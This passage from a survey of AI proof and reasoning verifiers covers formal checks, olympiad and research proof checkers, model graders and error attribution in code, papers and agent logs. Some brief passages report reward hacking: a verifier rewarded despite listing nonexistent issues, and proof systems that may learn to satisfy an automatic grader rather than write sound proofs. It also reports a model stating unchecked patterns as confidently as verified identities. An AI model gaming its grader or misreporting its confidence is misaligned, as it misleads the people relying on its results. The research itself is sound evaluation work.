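| Formal checks with the faithfulness threshold loosened or off | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Formal checks on whole steps instead of transitions | 60.9 | 62.3 |

With GPT-5.4, formal checks on badly chosen or badly translated claims were worse than none. Loosening the faithfulness threshold brought the score below that of the direct judge, and checking whole steps lowered the score by more than 20 points. Reviewing one transition at a time in plain words raised the smaller model's score from 53.7 to 71.1, and SymPy and Lean added less than three points to that. These experiments reused intermediate results from the full system, so a version designed from the start to work without one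 of the parts might do better.

In 43 of the 65 remaining mistakes on the olympiad set, FaithSieve correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step. Accuracy also varied by field. The system was right on all 40 linear algebra proofs but only 18 of the 30 in convex analysis, and it did no better than the direct judge in convex optimization.

### Earlier systems: VeriCoT and Safe

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies logic checks to reasoning outside mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, translates each step into a formula. The Z3 solver tests whether the formula follows from the facts so far, contradicts them, or does neither. If it does neither, the model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense, and Z3 repeats the test. A step fails if it contradicts earlier facts, if no premise supports it, or if the model can't translate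 it.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year until the model adds the premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues say that the system would report "at most 15" as a contradiction. But a ten-year-old satisfies both limits, so with the premise as they write it, Z3 would find no contradiction, only that "at most 15" doesn't follow.

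The table shows how much a pass was worth on three sets of questions. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of rules and facts) | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, where the rules are explicit, the verdict is informative. On biomedical questions, a chain that failed was almost as likely to end in the right answer as one that passed. Feng and colleagues measured whether answers were right, not steps, so some of the failed chains may have contained a bad step despite reaching the right answer. The most common failure was a step with no adequate premise. The model can also invent premises to justify a bad step, so the system uses another model call to screen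 them.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to help choose among several solutions to one problem. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement for each step. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the statement has the original inequality as its assumption and the transformed one as its goal. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A tiny neural network converts the sequence of states into a score for the whole solution, which Safe combines with a PRM's score.

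In a test on 500 MATH problems, each with five solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to choose from, using the Lean states alone gave 55.1% right answers, the best PRM alone gave 58.1%, and both together gave 60.0%. Combining a PRM with a model that scores whole answers gave 59.6%, or two problems fewer, so Lean helped only slightly more than a second learned scorer on this test. The gap was larger with one other solver, at 52.4% against 50.1%. Safe also needs four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM. Liu and colleagues warn that their translations and proofs are too noisy to score each step precisely, so Safe is not suited to locating the first error.

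### Restructuring the proof without formal language

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* keeps the modular structure of a formal proof but leaves the mathematics in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, and records which modules rely on which others. When the verifier checks a module, it assumes that the modules cited there are correct. Another model call reviews the verifier's objections and maps them back to the original steps.

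For example, one solution to an olympiad problem shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but {1, −2} meets only the first condition. The verifier receives the earlier result and the lemma without the rest of the proof in between, and flags the faulty inference.

On Hard2Verify, this method caught about as many incorrect steps as GPT-5.4 mini did when judging the original proofs directly, again with eight runs pooled under the any-error rule. But it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. As with FaithSieve on olympiad proofs, the improvement came largely from fewer false alarms. The team scored detection of all incorrect steps, not the location of the first error.

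The ablations suggest that rewriting the proof accounts for much of the improvement. A model that read the rewritten proof in a single call, without checking the modules separately, still beat the direct judge. Without the final review of objections, the method did worse than the direct judge, because some objections concern flaws that the rewriting introduced. How the proof is divided also seems to matter, since giving each original step its own call, with the full solution in view, took about 56 calls per solution to catch as many errors as one direct call.

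Pseudo-formalization has no proof-checking kernel, so a model can still accept a false module. But the method can handle mathematics that Lean's libraries don't yet cover, including research-level proofs.

### What a failed proof attempt shows

A prover may fail to prove a translated step because the step is false, the translation dropped a hypothesis, mathlib lacks a definition, or the prover is too weak or ran out of time. Liu and colleagues' prover proved 81% of 30,809 translated steps, and 72% of those in geometry. Their figures don't show how many of the unproved steps were false.

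A step that the prover fails to prove may well be sound, as an invented example shows. Suppose 900 of 1,000 steps are sound, and the prover succeeds on 85% of the sound steps and, because of bad translations, on 5% of the others. It leaves 135 sound and 95 unsound steps unproved, so 41% of the unproved steps are wrong, compared with 10% of all steps. Treating the first unproved step as the first error would be worse, because it would flag an error in about 80% of sound ten-step proofs if failures are independent. FaithSieve therefore records a timeout as inconclusive.

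Proving a step's negation is much stronger evidence of an error than failing to prove the step, provided the negation is the right one. The negation of "if x² = 9, then x = 3" is "some x has x² = 9 and is not 3", which is true. A careless translation might produce "if x² = 9, then x is not 3", which is also false, so the prover would fail to prove either the claim or this incorrect negation.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
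|---|---|---|
| The translation doesn't compile | Very little | A missing definition, or a slip by the solver that Lean can't express |
| The prover runs out of time | Slight doubt about the step | A weak prover or a missing hypothesis |
| Lean accepts a proof of the claim | The claim is true | An easier statement, or a false assumption |
| Lean accepts a proof of the negation | The claim is false | A hypothesis dropped in translation |

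A prover can prove a correctly translated claim even if the solver didn't justify it, because the prover supplies the missing argument. A justification gap can therefore pass every formal check. If such gaps count as errors, a human or model still has to check whether the solver's reasons support the claim.

A counterexample is the most useful result because a person can check it against the original sentence without relying on the translation. For example, the number 6 disproves the claim that every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 9.

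## Checking complete competition and research proofs

Olympiad proofs can run to a page or more and research proofs to dozens of pages, usually without numbered steps. Most systems that check such proofs split the text into single claims, check each claim against what comes before it, list the issues, recheck each issue, and then judge the proof.

A short invented proof can illustrate these stages. The theorem is that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3.

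1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, both factors are even, so 8 divides their product.
3. Since 3 does not divide p, it divides p − 1.
4. So 24 divides p² − 1.

### Critical errors and justification gaps

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) have their verifier classify every issue as either a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error is a false statement or invalid inference that breaks the logic of the proof. A justification gap is an incomplete argument for a conclusion that may be right.

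Step 2 has a justification gap, because two even factors guarantee only that 4 divides the product. The conclusion is still true, since p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers and 4 divides one of them, but the solver doesn't say this. Step 3 is a critical error, since p = 5 gives p − 1 = 4, which 3 does not divide. In fact, 3 divides one of the two factors, but not always p − 1.

When the verifier finds a gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and carries on, so it takes the factor of 8 as given. When it finds a critical error, it skips every step that relies on the error, which here would be step 4, but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as other cases. It quotes the words at fault for each issue, and Huang and Yang forbid it to correct anything. This is sensible, because a model that repairs a proof as it reads could take step 3 to mean "3 divides p − 1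 or p + 1" and pass it.

Suppose the verifier also objects that step 1 doesn't prove the factorisation. The second check should remove that objection, which leaves two issues. A strict annotator would name step 2 as the first error, while someone willing to fill in a small gap would name step 3. Huang and Yang reject a solution if critical errors or major gaps persist through repeated revisions, but they acknowledge that a minor gap can be just a concise argument. Even a critical error can be repairable. Step 3 needs only a one-line correction, and the theorem is true.

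### What a verifier adds to a proof-writing system

In Huang and Yang's pipeline, one model does every step. It writes a solution and then improves it in a second call, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt. Acting as the verifier, the model then lists the issues in the solution, and an optional further call removes any issues listed by mistake. The model revises the solution and verifies it again, repeating the cycle as needed. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

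The pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had let each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best. With the chosen solutions, GPT-5 earned 38.1% of the marks, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% and Grok 4 earned 21.4%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the pipeline also had its own solver prompt and a second round of reasoning, and could restart as often as it needed. Huang and Yang report no measurements of the verifier. Their impression from long use is that it rarely misses a critical error, that the passages it flags as critical errors nearly always need some revision, and that some of the gaps it reports would not count as gaps to a mathematician.

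Others have also graded the pipeline's output. On a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code, MathArena gave it 94.5%, against 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The gain was much smaller on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. On the harder half, human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.6% (37 of 210 marks) and the pipeline 24.8% (52 marks). Of the 15 extra marks, eight came from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), five from reworded IMO 2024 problems, and only two from the 18 new problems. Familiarity with the problems can't explain the university result, so it seems more likely that checking and revising help most when the model can already get close to a proof. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports another method that more than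 doubled the pipeline's expert-graded score with the same base model and about a tenth of the budget.

Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for the job, as they describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It lists the issues in a proof and gives a score *s′* of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the reward for matching an expert's score *s* was

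$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s| .$$

Under this reward, a verifier that matches an expert's score of 0.5 for a proof earns the full reward even if the issue it lists doesn't exist. The team therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed issues exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by that model's mark. A correct score with a nonexistent issue now earns little or nothing. The average mark for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were no more accurate than before. But the second model assigned those marks, and the verifier was trained to get high marks from it, so experts would have to read the analyses to confirm the gain.

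On hard problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times before revising any. It stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, with mathematical experts assessing the proofs.

A rule this strict makes false alarms more common. Even if each check wrongly rejected a sound proof only 1% of the time, 64 independent checks would together reject nearly half of the sound proofs. This matters less for a system that writes its own proofs, because it can write more, than for an author who has only one.

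### Model graders against human graders

Olympiad graders give each proof a mark from 0 to 7, so they have to judge how serious an error is as well as find it. They don't always agree. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 proofs by three models. Where more than one expert graded a proof, their marks were within a point 87.5% of the time. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators grading a different set were within a point 85% of the time, but gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time.

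IMO-GradingBench, also from Luong and colleagues, tests models on 1,000 human-graded solutions. The model sees only the problem and the solution and must label the solution correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four classes are about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. Of the five models tested, all from 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 54.0%, and the others scored between 44.3% and 52.5%.

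The same team reports much better agreement for ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its scores for 14 public models correlated at 0.93 with human scores on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench and at 0.96 on the easier half. But each score is an average over 30 problems, so grading errors in opposite directions cancel out. A grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof, and Luong and colleagues recommend that people check individual results.

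Model graders mostly err by being too generous. The table shows the average number of points each grader gave above (+) or below (−) the human mark. The first five rows come from Ma and colleagues, and the last four are models that Ospanov and colleagues tested with MathArena's grading prompt.

| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
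| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | +1.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | +2.24 |

Most of the improvement in Ma and colleagues' results comes from the marking scheme. Five of their six graders had a smaller average error with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and a reference solution. Their best grader, ProofGrader, combines several runs and is off by 0.93 points on average. But the experts used the same schemes, so part of the graders' agreement with them comes from sharing a scheme. New theorems have no marking scheme, so the middle column is a better guide for them.

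Newer models are not clearly better graders. With every aid, Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded Ospanov and colleagues' set more generously than its predecessor graded Ma and colleagues'. But the sets differ. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems, so most of each solution is sound, which may make it more convincing than a model's own failed attempt. Their set is also small, with 48 solutions to six problems.

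They measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The two annotators reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with all the aids, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The team's method, MABGrader, asks a model to defend each possible mark from 0 to 7, then has the same model rate how fair each defence is and spend more attempts on the promising marks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.63 with MABGrader, compared with 0.46 with a majority vote over 16 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best grader of the four, stayed at 0.66.

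Generous grading can also inflate the reported progress of systems that write proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an automatic grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, where human graders gave it 61.9%. A stricter scoring rule lowered the figure to 57.7%. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* recommends treating such gaps as a possible sign that a system has learned to satisfy the grader rather than to write sound proofs.

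When looking for the first error, the most worrying mistakes are on proofs that are nearly right. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), ProofAutoGrader labelled 98 "almost" solutions as fully correct and 27 as incorrect. A replacement grader produced by automated search reduced the 98 to 70 but recognised fewer of the fully correct solutions. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) are more positive, finding that models reliably flag incorrect solutions, even subtly incorrect ones, but are weak at awarding partial credit.

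### Twenty-one research-level proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested whether a detailed written record of each step helps a model check research mathematics. The test used 21 proofs answering questions from FirstProof, a set of ten research problems. Eleven are valid, of which nine are by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia and two are by OpenAI. The ten invalid proofs are a claimed solution that OpenAI had to withdraw, an Aletheia proof known as 7A, and eight that the organisers of FirstProof had collected from other model runs.

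Sun's agent runs on GPT-5.4 and keeps a file for each step. The file contains the author's words, the assertion *a* that the step should establish, and three lists. The local context Γ holds the facts that the step takes from the proof itself. The external knowledge Σ holds outside theorems, and the background theory T holds routine rules such as arithmetic. The step is valid if

$$\Gamma \cup \Sigma \vdash_{T} a ,$$

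which means that the assertion follows from the first two lists by the routine rules. The agent has to write out every outside theorem exactly as the step uses it, with a proof or a precise source and a reason why it applies.

For step 2 of the invented proof, the record would contain "p is odd" in Γ and "8 divides the product of two consecutive even numbers" in Σ. The author never stated the second fact, but the agent can prove it in a line and mark the step VERIFIED. For step 3, no true statement leads from the context to the assertion, and p = 5 refutes it. The agent would mark the step FLAWED, which requires an explicit witness such as a counterexample or an invalid inference. A step that the agent can neither justify nor refute stays OPEN.

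When the agent marks a step FLAWED, it must confirm the flaw under a separate prompt. It rechecks the definitions, hypotheses and sources, and checks whether the witness really shows that the author's sentence is false or the inference invalid. If the objection concerns only wording or a convention, the step goes back to OPEN. The agent doesn't recheck VERIFIED steps, which Sun leaves for future work. It accepts a proof when every step is VERIFIED. It rejects a proof after a confirmed flaw or after five attempts in a row without progress, so a rejection may mean only that the agent got stuck.

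Sun ran each system three times and counted an invalid proof as caught only if the system also identified a faulty step. The table gives the averages.

| System | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one global reading | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, told to read strictly, sentence by sentence | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, plain notes on each sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
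| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Codex is OpenAI's software for running its models as agents. Reading the whole proof once found the error in about eight of the ten invalid proofs. The step-level agent caught all ten, but its total matches that of the system that took plain notes on each sentence without the three lists. Sun describes the agent as significantly better than its rivals, which the table doesn't support. The results do suggest that working through a proof in small written pieces works better than reading it whole.

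Only the agent caught the error in Proof 7A. The proof relies on the rule that a double cover of a space has twice the space's compactly supported Euler characteristic, a topological quantity. Aletheia stated this as a general fact, but it fails for some infinite spaces, including the kind the proof needs. The rule sounds standard, so a reader can easily pass over it. The agent has to record it on a separate line, where it needs a proof or a source.

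Sun then cut the 7A text down to the faulty argument, added an assumption that might distract the agent, and ran the test ten more times. The agent rejected the proof nine times. In the other run, it marked the faulty step valid at the start without checking it carefully. Some of the rejections were correct, but for a bad reason. The agent objected that the claim contradicted earlier statements, which is expected in a proof by contradiction. Sun acknowledges this problem, which a score based only on the verdict and the step wouldn't reveal.

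The three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify were Aletheia's 7B, 10A and 10B. In 7B, experts in the field take for granted that a certain group is linear (roughly, that matrices can represent it), and the agent did not accept this assumption. In the two proofs of problem 10, the agent objected that a matrix with the stated property can have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. Specialists assume that these matrices have no such zeros. The agent verified 7B after Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, but a referee with a new theorem would have no such sketch to give it. During that check, the agent raised two false alarms, one because a web search had returned a different version of a formula, and withdrew both in the confirmation phase.

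Twenty-one proofs are too few to establish much about any of these rates. Catching all ten flawed proofs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26% at the 95% level, and accepting eight of the eleven valid proofs is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 39% to 94%. Repeating the test three times on the same proofs doesn't narrow these ranges. Two unstated conventions account for all three failures on valid proofs.

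Public discussion of FirstProof also complicates the results. Sun discarded any run whose logs mentioned it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked only to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from FirstProof material online. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 could also have seen such material in training without mentioning it in a log, and Gemini may just be better at checking proofs. A test on unpublished proofs would help settle the question.

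### Catching a model's errors in new results

A user who isn't a specialist can catch some errors by comparing a model's results with numbers known to be right. Padhi (2026) describes this in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*. Between June and August 2026, Padhi worked on open challenges from the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Anthropic's Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical training was one university calculus course, chose the problems, ran the computations and looked for errors.

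Padhi describes Claude's typical failure as fluent, plausible and wrong. In one case, a sign error corrupted two days of output and was found only because the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term. In another, a pattern held for five values and failed at the sixth. Claude reported such patterns as confidently as identities it had verified symbolically.

Checking each step against the one before can miss an error that the steps share. One of the arguments was a chain of five reductions, each of which agreed with the one before. Padhi tested the chain with a twenty-line script that compared its end with seven exact values obtained independently, and all seven matched. Padhi also had Claude design checks of its own output, including trying a new tool on a solved problem first and running a version of a computation that should fail.

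Such checks are strongest when the result is a number. One of Padhi's results concerns Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a rectangular bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. Padhi reports that a 10-by-42 bar has exactly three winning first moves, and a separately written program can confirm that. Several other results are general theorems. Agreement with known values makes a theorem more credible but can't show that its proof has no gap, so a specialist still has to read the proof. Computation would also have been less help with the error in 7A, which was a false general rule. Padhi's paper is a preprint by one author, and the list of errors includes only those that somebody noticed.

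### False alarms and missed errors

How strict a verifier should be depends on who acts on its objections. Suppose a journal receives 100 proofs, of which 80 are sound, and Sun's rates hold. The step-level agent would catch all 20 flawed proofs and reject about 22 sound ones. The system with plain notes would catch 18 and reject about 15 sound ones. The agent would therefore catch two more flawed proofs but reject about seven more sound ones, so it is the better choice if missing an error is worse than raising three or four false alarms.

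Catching errors probably justifies the false alarms if a referee reads each objection, since a false alarm then takes up perhaps an hour or two, while a published false theorem can mislead people for years. But an editor who treats the agent's rejections as final will wrongly reject more than a quarter of sound proofs. Referees should therefore confirm an objection themselves before sending it to an author.

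Missed errors matter more in a batch of machine-written proofs where only 10 of 100 are sound. If the agent misses one flawed proof in ten, as it did in the repeated runs on 7A, it will accept 9 flawed proofs, so nearly half of what it accepts will be wrong even if it accepts all 10 sound ones. Sun's 21 proofs can't rule out a miss rate that high.

A strict verifier is most useful to authors checking their own drafts. They can dismiss a silly objection in minutes, and a false alarm often shows where a reader outside the field would get lost. Aletheia's 7B would have been clearer with a sentence saying that the group is linear. Huang and Yang likewise encourage the solver to rewrite a passage that the verifier misread.

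As with Lean provers, failing to confirm a step is much weaker evidence of an error than finding a counterexample. Sun's agent distinguishes the two in its record of each step, but not in its final rejection. It is better to ask the author about an unconfirmed step, since they may only need to add a reference or state a convention.

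## Locating errors in science, code and agent logs

A mathematical solution usually contains almost everything needed to check it. The pencil problem, for example, states that a pen costs 2 euros. But suppose an AI agent prepares a real invoice for the same stock. At step 4 it takes the price from a list that the supplier replaced in June, and at step 60 it sends the wrong total. Every calculation in between is correct and nothing in the log contradicts the old price, so a verifier has to consult a document outside the log. The verifier may also have to decide whether "the whole stock" includes damaged pens, and two careful people could disagree about that. Someone who notices the wrong total has to trace it back 56 steps to find the error.

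### Scoring a flag by its reason

A verifier can reject a faulty answer without having found the fault. Location tests in mathematics partly guard against this by asking for the number of the faulty step, but an answer that cites an outdated document isn't divided into steps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) instead had judges pick a reason from a fixed list, such as "replaced", "content error" or "unsupported". A judge gets credit for catching an outdated citation only if it picks "replaced".

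The data come from 48 cases in which one internet standard replaced another, according to the publisher's index. Each faulty answer cites the old standard for a date after its replacement. Three matching answers are correct: one cites the new standard, one cites the old standard for a date before the replacement, and one cites an old standard that a later one amended but did not replace.

In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation and neither document. It objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11. When it could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, it objected to 43 of 48 faulty answers and gave the right reason each time. It also objected to 22 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the new standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date.

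Giving the right reason isn't enough to show that a model can detect an error either. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, gave the right reason for 42 of the 48 faulty answers, but it also wrongly objected to the document's date in 43 of the 48 matching correct answers, which cited the same standards before they were replaced. It apparently objected to old documents whatever the question's date, which would not be visible from the faulty answers alone.

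Outside evidence can also mislead a verifier. Shah and colleagues gave the judges a record of which standards had replaced which, with half the replacements missing. The table shows how many of the 24 faults missing from the record each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With a record that lists the old standard as in force | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
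| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing the record's wording to the accurate "no replacement recorded" recovered few of the errors that judges had stopped catching. The warning recovered many more for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 amended standards with the warning and none without it. In mathematics, a reference solution helped most models find errors, but those references were complete. The results on the record come from four judges and one collection of documents, so other judges may rely less on such a record.

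### Errors in published papers

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduce SPOT, a set of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. They kept an error only if the paper's own authors had acknowledged it, which avoids most disputes over labels. A model reads the whole paper, about 12,000 tokens and 18 images on average, and lists every error it finds with a location and description. It gets credit only if the location matches and GPT-4.1 judges that the description refers to the labelled error.

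The best of the ten models, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. It found about 19 errors and raised about 300 unmatched objections, or nearly four objections per paper. Some of the unmatched objections may be correct, since authors don't acknowledge every error. Experts reviewed the objections that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised to two of the papers and found one real error missing from the labels, a wrong unit.

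The experts also found objections that sounded expert but were wrong. A gap in the proofs of two theorems had invalidated most of one mathematics paper, but both models objected only to the one section that the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was measured before mixing and the other was for the final mixture. The paper omits the calculation that connects them, though a chemist would supply it.

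Reasoning-trained models did best on errors in equations and proofs, as they do on Hard2Verify. Within four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of these errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%, while every other model found fewer than 5%. But GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of duplicated figures, while o3 and Gemini found none.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single call to a newer model would have caught more than half of 29 equation and proof errors in 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. That is a large improvement, but this part of SPOT suits language models best. All 26 papers have a known error, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would report errors in a sound paper.

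### Right verdicts on code with wrong explanations

A model can correctly report that code is flawed and still lead a programmer to repair the wrong line. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory that it has already released. The function removes an entry from an index, releases the entry's memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is the flaw. An out-of-date comment misled a model into assuming that removing the entry from the index also released its memory, so it blamed the next line. The model correctly called the function vulnerable and named the right type of flaw, but repairing the line it blamed would leave the real flaw in place.

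Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged and explained whether each function in 64 pairs was vulnerable, where each pair had one vulnerable function and one repaired function. Their verdicts were right for 46% to 60% of the functions, which is close to chance. Two security experts read the explanations and found that 19% to 34% of the responses contained claims they could not verify from the code supplied, such as what a function outside the excerpt does.

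The missing code matters most for resource leaks, where a program never releases something it has opened. To confirm a leak, a verifier has to follow every path out of the function, and some paths continue in code outside the excerpt. In a larger test, models flagged 75% of the real leaks and 73% of the safe functions, so a flag was almost no evidence of a leak.

VERA, an auditing system by Hu and colleagues, has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the variables and memory operations, every change of state along each path through the code, a judgment on each type of flaw, and the verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record, six mainly by program and two by a language model. Hu and colleagues tested VERA by planting errors in records and comparing it with language models that made the same checks unaided. The table gives results for use-after-free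 flaws. The first number in each cell is the percentage of planted errors that the check caught, and the second is the percentage of records with a different planted error that the same check wrongly flagged.

| Planted error | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable or operation missing, invented or given a wrong initial state | 53 / 0 | 62 / 13 | 69 / 30 | 98 / 1 |
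| Step added to the trace or dropped from it | 59 / 0 | 16 / 2 | 73 / 35 | 100 / 0 |
| Wrong change of state | 100 / 1 | 0 / 9 | 62 / 26 | 100 / 0 |
| Verdict contradicts the record | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 9 | 100 / 19 |

Mistral Large did much better than VERA on the first two rows, with almost no false alarms, so the figures from Hu and colleagues don't support their conclusion that VERA matches or beats the language models on every check done by program. They also planted the errors, where possible, in records that VERA had already passed, which helps keep its false alarms low. As in mathematics, programs were very reliable for errors that could be written as a program check. Mistral Large was the only judge that did well on unsupported assumptions.

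VERA flagged faults in the reasoning about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. For example, it flagged a wrong change of state in 39% of each group. The most likely reason is that a model whose verdicts are close to guesses is often right by luck. Many of VERA's flags, which are not human labels, may also concern faults that don't affect the verdict.

### Finding the step that made an agent fail

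Research on agent logs usually looks for a decisive error instead of the first false step. In the Who&When dataset, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it for a failed run as

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting the mistake at step } t \text{ turns the failure into a success}\,\}.$$

The dataset has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first annotations. A mistake that the agents later repair doesn't count, although ProcessBench would label it.

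The team tested whether GPT-4o could find the mistake in a log by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step after another until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the published results over two kinds of systems, with and without the right answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent named | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
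| Whole log | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The best method for identifying the faulty step beat random guessing by less than three percentage points. Going step by step also helped GPT-4 locate errors in BIG-Bench Mistake, but it scored 53% there. Log length probably explains much of the difference, because accuracy fell close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

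These are models from 2024 and early 2025, and researchers have since built larger tests. Who&When Pro has 12,326 runs with planted errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple classifier could find many of these errors using only the word frequencies in each step, without seeing the other steps. In one system, an agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of that system, while GPT-4.1, which saw the whole run, found it in 58.8%.

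The wording of the planted step reveals the error, and the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1's score fell by about 4.

Another test, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier tied at 50.3% overall, but the classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The planted and natural errors also come from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who chose a verifier by its score on planted errors could easily pick one that is worse at finding natural errors. PRMBench raises the same concern in mathematics.

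### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

The labels in Who&When come from experts who read finished logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such a label can't separate the cause of a failure from something that accompanied it. A decisive error is defined by reference to a corrected run, so the direct test is to correct the error and rerun the agent.

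*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests models in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue on its own five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times, to measure how often the agent would have recovered anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

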